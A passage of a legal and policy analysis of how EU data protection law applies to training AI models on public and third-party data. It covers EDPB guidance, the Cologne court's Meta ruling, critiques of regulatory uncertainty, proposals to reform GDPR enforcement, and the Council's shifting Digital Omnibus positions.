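German regulators reportedly wanted to keep Meta from using anything that people had posted before 27 May 2025, because those users could not have expected their posts to train an AI model. Barczentewicz agrees with the board that reasonable expectations matter. But he argues that most people understand technology only superficially, and that no company could ever rely on legitimate interest if people had to foresee a technology in any detail. He asks whether anyone would have declared search engines illegal in 1998 because they were new. The posts Meta wanted to use were public, and people have known for years that search engines and scrapers collect public pages. He quotes the regulator of Baden-Württemberg, which accepts that people may expect others to reuse what they publish online but has a reservation about content that someone else has posted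 about them.

Recital 47 makes this harder than he allows, since it refers to expectations at the time of collection. Someone who posted holiday pictures in 2012 may have expected strangers to see them without expecting Meta to build a product from them. The Cologne court also refused to infer users' expectations from what AI companies commonly do. It said that scraping may be common, but that social networks often promise protection against it, as Meta does in its own terms. At the hearing, Hamburg's regulator added that users may expect a platform to improve its existing service with their data, but hardly to develop a separate model that is open to everyone.

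The court found that users could reasonably expect AI training only on posts made from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had first announced. Hamburg would have set the date at 27 May 2025. The court still allowed Meta to use older posts, because users could object or make them private. It reached the result Barczentewicz wanted, but on a premise he had rejected. His fear that new technology would become unlawful assumes that processing is unlawful whenever people don't expect it. The board and the court both treat the lack of expectation as one factor that safeguards can outweigh.

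### The draft guidelines on web scraping

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) are its most detailed statement on third-party data so far. The board adopted them in draft on 7 July 2026 and set a feedback period from 8 July to 30 October, so the text may still change.

They do not confirm Barczentewicz's greatest worry, that regulators would rule out training on public data. The board thinks consent will most probably not work for scraping and treats legitimate interest as the usual basis. It again suggests a right to object in advance, and does not require developers to delete a model after a later objection. It admits that developers cannot currently remove personal data from a trained model easily. It also sets no cut-off date for older posts. In one example, a developer collects social media pages and forum posts going back twenty years.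 The board treats the age of this material as one reason a public notice can replace individual messages, and not as a reason to forbid the training, though the example concerns only the duty to inform.

It gives two contrasting cases of what users can reasonably expect. They can expect outsiders to train AI on what they upload if the platform is open to everyone, does not prohibit scraping and tells them that scraping may happen, but not if it blocks crawlers and says that it does not allow AI training. This approach is more practical than asking what the public knew about AI in a given year, but the answer depends on each site's settings and notices.

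The board also describes a text model for which the balance "may generally be considered as met". Its developer uses only freely accessible content that people have manifestly made public themselves, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation, names its sources and makes it easier for people to exercise their rights. This is a real concession, but few large scrapes will satisfy the first condition, because people constantly write about one another. Barczentewicz had already argued that such material can be sorted only to a limited extent at scale. In Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), lawyers make the related criticism that the board acknowledges what developers cannot know or undo but does not always adjust its demands to match.

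The guidelines leave two of his concerns open. The board discusses freedom of expression as something scraping may endanger, but does not develop the public's interest in information as a consideration in the developer's favour. It also excludes data an organisation already holds from the guidelines, so they do not settle whether a platform must ask its own users for consent. A company in Meta's position still has to rely on the 2024 opinion and an interim judgment.

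The draft covers sensitive data, which the board left out of its 2024 opinion. Both the board and the Cologne court rely on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that the Article 9 prohibition binds a search engine only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities. The Cologne court held that an existing exception covers sensitive facts that users publicly post about themselves. For facts about other people, it held that the prohibition takes effect only once the person concerned asks for removal, and said that the main proceedings might require a reference to the Court of Justice. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025) calls this reasoning compelling and warns that a blanket ban would make AI training in Europe virtually impossible.

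The board accepts the comparison with search engines only for sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally and despite its precautions. It expects the developer to filter data before collection, delete any sensitive data it later finds, test whether anyone can extract such data from the model, and keep monitoring the output. The draft would require much more of developers than the Cologne court, which allowed them to wait for requests. But developers would have a way to satisfy Article 9 without proving that every sensitive fact in the training set falls under one of the listed exceptions.

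## Legal uncertainty and the case for reforming enforcement

At the start of 2025, a company planning an AI product for Europe had the opinion but not yet the Cologne judgment or the draft scraping guidelines. In his direct reply to the opinion, Barczentewicz mainly argues that it was of little use to such a company.

### The argument from uncertainty

The opinion lists measures a developer can take, but no authority promises that any combination of them will be enough. A start-up could filter its data, publish notices and offer an early opt-out, and still learn a year or two later that one national authority considers all of it inadequate. Barczentewicz concludes that an entrepreneur with a choice would avoid the EU. He argues that the authorities can get this result without openly banning AI, which would have been politically unpalatable. They kept as much discretion as they could, and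 this, combined with heavy fines, deters investment at the margins, "consciously or not".

This kind of uncertainty probably hurts small companies most, since they can't pay lawyers in several countries or absorb a large fine. The reply doesn't distinguish between small and large companies, but Barczentewicz wrote a few weeks later that even good guidance favors larger companies because complying with it is expensive.

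### Evidence that products came late or not at all

Barczentewicz names no product that the opinion delayed or stopped. His argument is about incentives, and in March 2026 he conceded that many entrepreneurs are unaware of the risk, which means it cannot deter them.

Some products reached Europe late. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about two months after most other countries, because the Irish regulator had asked for more information about privacy. Meta paused its training plan in 2024. That July it also said it would not release its multimodal Llama models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable.

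All three cases came before the opinion, so they show at most the uncertainty that the board was supposed to reduce. In the first two, a regulator had also raised specific concerns, so the companies were not just guessing what regulators might object to. The Llama decision fits Barczentewicz's argument best, but the explanation for it comes from Meta, which wanted looser rules. Five months after the opinion, Meta went ahead with its training on the legal basis the board had discussed.

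The evidence on the GDPR as a whole is better. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Their figures reflect all of the GDPR's negative effects, though, including those of clear rules.

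A start-up that never considers Europe leaves no record of that, so the lack of examples doesn't refute Barczentewicz's argument. It is plausible that legal uncertainty deters start-ups from Europe, but nobody has shown how large the opinion's effect was.

### Could the authorities have promised more?

The board says in its defence that the request was too broad for anything but general considerations, which is true but only a partial answer. A general opinion can't establish whether a particular developer has done enough.

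Barczentewicz wants privacy regulators to publish "safe harbors", in which they commit not to act against anyone who meets certain clear conditions. Regulators in many fields already do this, and they can revise the conditions later. He thinks privacy regulators could do so without new legislation. If they object that the law gives them no such authority, he replies that they read it creatively when they want stricter rules.

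His best example is the French regulator, the CNIL, whose AI guidelines apply the same GDPR yet label specific steps as "most likely" to comply. Barczentewicz admits that this may sound like faint praise. The board has since moved in this direction. Its July 2026 draft on web scraping describes a careful developer whose training would generally pass the balancing test, which comes close to a safe harbor. The 2024 opinion could have included examples like that, so the board's defence explains only part of the opinion's vagueness.

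A safe harbor from one regulator would still leave gaps. The CNIL represents only France, and in a cross-border case the other authorities can outvote it on the board. People can also sue a company directly for damages under the GDPR, and a regulator's promise does not bind the courts. Only lawmakers could close these gaps, and they would have to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Privacy campaigners dislike the same vagueness for the opposite reason. *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, compares the opinion to an inkblot in which everyone sees what they want to see. EDRi fears that companies will use the ambiguities to evade the law. It also complains that the board concentrated on legitimate interest, which EDRi thinks created a way to use personal data without permission.

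The two sides' complaints are compatible, so the fact that both are unhappy doesn't show that the board got the balance right. A large company with a legal department can choose the reading that suits it and defend it for years, while a small one stays away. In that case the opinion would be too lax for some developers and too threatening for others, and clearer rules would help with both problems. The two sides would still disagree about what those rules should be, since EDRi wants more consent and Barczentewicz wants assurance for those who train without it.

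### Why Barczentewicz blames the regulators

Barczentewicz blames the GDPR's implementation more than its text. Recital 4 says that data protection is not an absolute right and that authorities must balance it against other rights, and the legitimate interest test also requires balancing. The economist Judith Arnal (2025) also blames implementation.

Barczentewicz attributes what he calls privacy myopia to how the institutions work. The authorities can impose enormous fines, but nobody holds them accountable for the effects on innovation, free expression or economic security. They leave it to the company under investigation to argue for those interests, and he thinks a company is a poor advocate for them. It may care about its users' access to information only as far as that serves its business. An established company may even welcome strict privacy rules because they keep competitors out.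 No one speaks for the people who would have benefited from a product that never appeared. Competition authorities sometimes intervene, but their remit is narrow.

This last part of the argument is good, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. His claims about motives are less well supported. In the reply, Barczentewicz writes that he suspects regulators privately believe privacy outweighs everything else, but he offers no evidence. He treats the French and Hamburg regulators as exceptions that the majority overrules. He would also have to treat Ireland's acceptance of Meta's plan and much of the board's 2026 draft as exceptions, and with that many, his general claim about regulators looks less certain.

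The authorities' legal duty is also broader than he suggests. Under Article 51 of the GDPR, they must both protect people's rights and facilitate the free flow of personal data within the EU. He complains that nobody enforces the second part of this duty. Courts could, since companies can appeal against fines, but the reply leaves discussion of the courts "for another day".

Barczentewicz returned to these issues in March 2026. It had taken five years to establish that WhatsApp could sue, and the courts had still not decided the substance of its case. In a case brought by the Irish regulator, the General Court confirmed that the board can direct a national authority to widen an investigation. Barczentewicz objects that the judges did not meaningfully examine whether the board's position was balanced. But national courts can be quicker. The Cologne judges weighed Meta's interests against those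 of its users and ruled a day after the hearing.

### The reform options and the independence requirement

The reply offers three ways to change enforcement, all in outline:

1. Officials who are directly accountable to politics would enforce the GDPR, because weighing fundamental rights against each other is a political question.
2. The power to impose penalties would move to authorities with a wider mandate, which he provisionally calls "innovation and rights protection authorities".
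3. Privacy regulators would keep investigating but would have to bring lawsuits in ordinary courts and convince a judge.

Any of these has to fit Article 8(3) of the Charter and Article 16(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which require independent authorities to control compliance with data protection rules. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice held that the German states could not keep their regulators for the private sector under government oversight, because the regulators had to act with "complete independence", free from direct and indirect outside influence. The court was interpreting the GDPR's predecessor, but in a 2012 case against Austria it also traced the requirement to the Charter and the Treaty.

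That rules out the first option, at least if ministers could give instructions or decide cases themselves. Barczentewicz presents this option as abandoning "the current interpretation" of independence, and in March he mentions only Article 52 of the GDPR as the obstacle. Lawmakers can amend Article 52 by ordinary legislation, but not the Charter or the Treaty, and the Court of Justice has final authority over how both are interpreted.

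The second option could be compatible with both texts, since neither requires the independent authority to deal with privacy alone. In the German case, the court accepted that a parliament may define the regulators' powers, appoint their leadership and require them to report to it. But the new authority would have to be just as independent as the old one, so "accountability" could mean reports and legal duties but not dismissal for an unwelcome decision. Barczentewicz later found a model for this in Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which requires the Information Commissioner to consider innovation, competition and crime prevention and to report to Parliament every year. Britain is no longer bound by the Charter, but these duties do not obviously conflict with it.

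The third option is the easiest to defend, because it already exists in part. Denmark's legal system does not allow regulators to impose fines of this kind, so Article 83(9) of the GDPR lets the Danish regulator initiate a fine and the courts impose it. Its drawback is delay, and Barczentewicz himself complains about how long the courts take.

By March 2026 he had combined the second and third options into a more detailed plan. The authorities would still investigate, but in major cross-border cases they would present their findings to a new EU tribunal of generalist judges, economists and experts in the relevant industry. The tribunal would have to explain in each decision how it had weighed data protection against other rights and economic realities. Its advocates general would argue for interests other than data protection, which he says nobody currently represents. The tribunal would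 also review the board's guidelines and opinions before they became final.

He says this needs no Treaty change, because Article 257 TFEU allows specialised courts attached to the General Court. Such courts decide "certain classes of action or proceeding" at first instance. Deciding on a fine might fit that description, but approving guidelines in advance looks much less like a court's work. The Unified Patent Court, which he cites as a precedent, doesn't help his case much, because member states created it by a separate international agreement. The EU has set up only one specialised court under its own treaties, for staff disputes, and dissolved it in 2016.

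The tribunal is also a poor match for his complaint that companies cannot predict how an authority will judge them. A tribunal that weighs more interests in every case might reach better decisions, but they would not be easier to predict, at least until it had built up a body of precedents. Safe harbors would improve predictability much sooner. He also cites a milder proposal by Luca Bolognini and Enrico Capparelli, which would leave the institutions as they are and require each authority to assess in advance how a decision would affect innovation, competitiveness and other rights. This would be easier to reconcile with independence than his tribunal.

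### What the Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed legislation to settle some of the questions the opinion had left to the authorities. A new Article 88c would specify that developing and operating AI can rest on legitimate interest, and would give people an unconditional right to object. A new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that incidentally end up in training sets.

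The Commission also wanted to change the definition of personal data. In the wording quoted by the National Law Review, information about someone "is not necessarily personal data for every other person or entity" merely because somebody else can identify that person. It would be personal data for an organisation only if that organisation could realistically identify the person. Under Article 41a, the Commission would then have specified when pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, fall outside the GDPR for a given recipient.

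ICLE supported most of this in the comments that Barczentewicz wrote. The industry association CCIA Europe also welcomed Article 88c, but in its *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) it describes the article as codifying what the opinion already accepted, and asks for more legal certainty. That supports Barczentewicz's warning that new wording would achieve little by itself. He argued that the same authorities would interpret it and could attach enough conditions to the AI clause to recreate the old uncertainty.

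The board and the European Data Protection Supervisor replied in February 2026 with a joint opinion. Clifford Chance's *EDPB and EDPS opine on bold changes to European digital regulation* (2026) reports that they broadly supported the attempts to harmonise rules and reduce paperwork. But in their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) "strongly urge" lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data, which they said went against the case law and would significantly narrow the concept. They also wanted the board's guidance on pseudonymisation instead of Commission rules. EDRi (2026) took the same position.

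Barczentewicz saw this as the enforcer asking to set the scope of the law it enforces. His objection has merit because companies could challenge binding Commission rules in court, whereas the General Court has refused to review a non-binding opinion of the board. But the Commission has its own interest in the outcome, because it is trying to make the EU more competitive, and the definition determines how far a fundamental right extends. He also criticises the 47-page joint opinion for not discussing whether the enforcement system works. The Commission's bill did not propose changes to that system, so the omission is weak evidence that the regulators are reluctant to examine themselves.

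### The Council's changes of course

The Council, where member states negotiate, began by removing much of the proposal. Its first compromise, in February, deleted the new definition and Article 41a, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. Its second, dated 15 April, rejected Article 88c, according to the agency's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) had welcomed the first deletions but still called on lawmakers to reject the whole bill.

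In June, Barczentewicz responded to the third draft, dated 21 May, which moved the AI clause into a non-binding recital and dropped the unconditional right to object. He thought both sides had lost, because developers would not get their clearer legal basis and the public would not get the stronger right that was meant to come with it. The draft also gave the board new tasks, including an opinion on pseudonymisation within twelve months. Under another recital, national authorities should make sure that their guidance "does not contradict" the board's on the same subject. This could make it harder for the CNIL to be more helpful than other national authorities.

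Denmark made a similar complaint in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026). It said that no single change was a red line but that together the changes left little simplification, and it gave the removal of Article 88c as an example.

The Council then reversed itself on AI and restored the clause in a draft of 3 September, as Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October. Cornelißen (2026) describes that position in *Daten-Omnibus*, and the table compares it with the two earlier texts.

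| | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Depends on who holds the data | Existing definition; part of the idea in a recital | Existing definition; new Article 25a on pseudonymised data |
| Who clarifies pseudonymisation | Commission, after consulting the board | The board | The board |
| Legitimate interest for AI | Article 88c | Recital only | Article 88bis |
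| Right to object | Unconditional | Ordinary right in Article 21 | Ordinary right in Article 21 |
| Sensitive data in training sets | New exception | Exception kept but narrowed | Narrow exception |

Barczentewicz's June criticism is therefore partly out of date. He had asked for the AI clause to return as a binding article, and it did, though without the unconditional right to object that he also wanted. Article 25a restores part of the new definition, so that pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. Cornelißen notes that this matters to companies buying pseudonymised training data. It would do little for a developer that scrapes the web, where people appear under their real names. Barczentewicz's main demand remains unmet, because neither Cornelißen nor White reports any change to who investigates, decides and imposes fines.

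The privacy group noyb sees the new article as a surrender. Its *AI* (2026) calls the article a "digital expropriation" and says it would automatically make using personal data for AI lawful. Cornelißen instead reads the article as referring to the existing legal basis of legitimate interest, so companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. If that is right, noyb exaggerates, but developers would also gain less than the headlines suggest. They could be sure that legitimate interest is available in principle, which the board had already accepted in 2024, but they would still not know how many safeguards are enough.

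noyb also lists Germany among the supporters. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against the text with Austria and Estonia. The German objections he describes concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so the vote says little about Germany's view of AI training.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must agree on its position before it can negotiate with the Council, and Rudl expects that in February 2027. Tar (2026) reports in *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's civil liberties committee had a draft in June that would delete several of the proposed relaxations of the GDPR. A joint draft with the industry committee later that month largely kept the earlier draft's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act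 expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) grades them by their effect on privacy. By its count, the centre-right European People's Party did most to loosen protection, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left mostly tried to strengthen it. noyb is a campaign group, but its grades suggest that Parliament could still change the AI clause in either direction.
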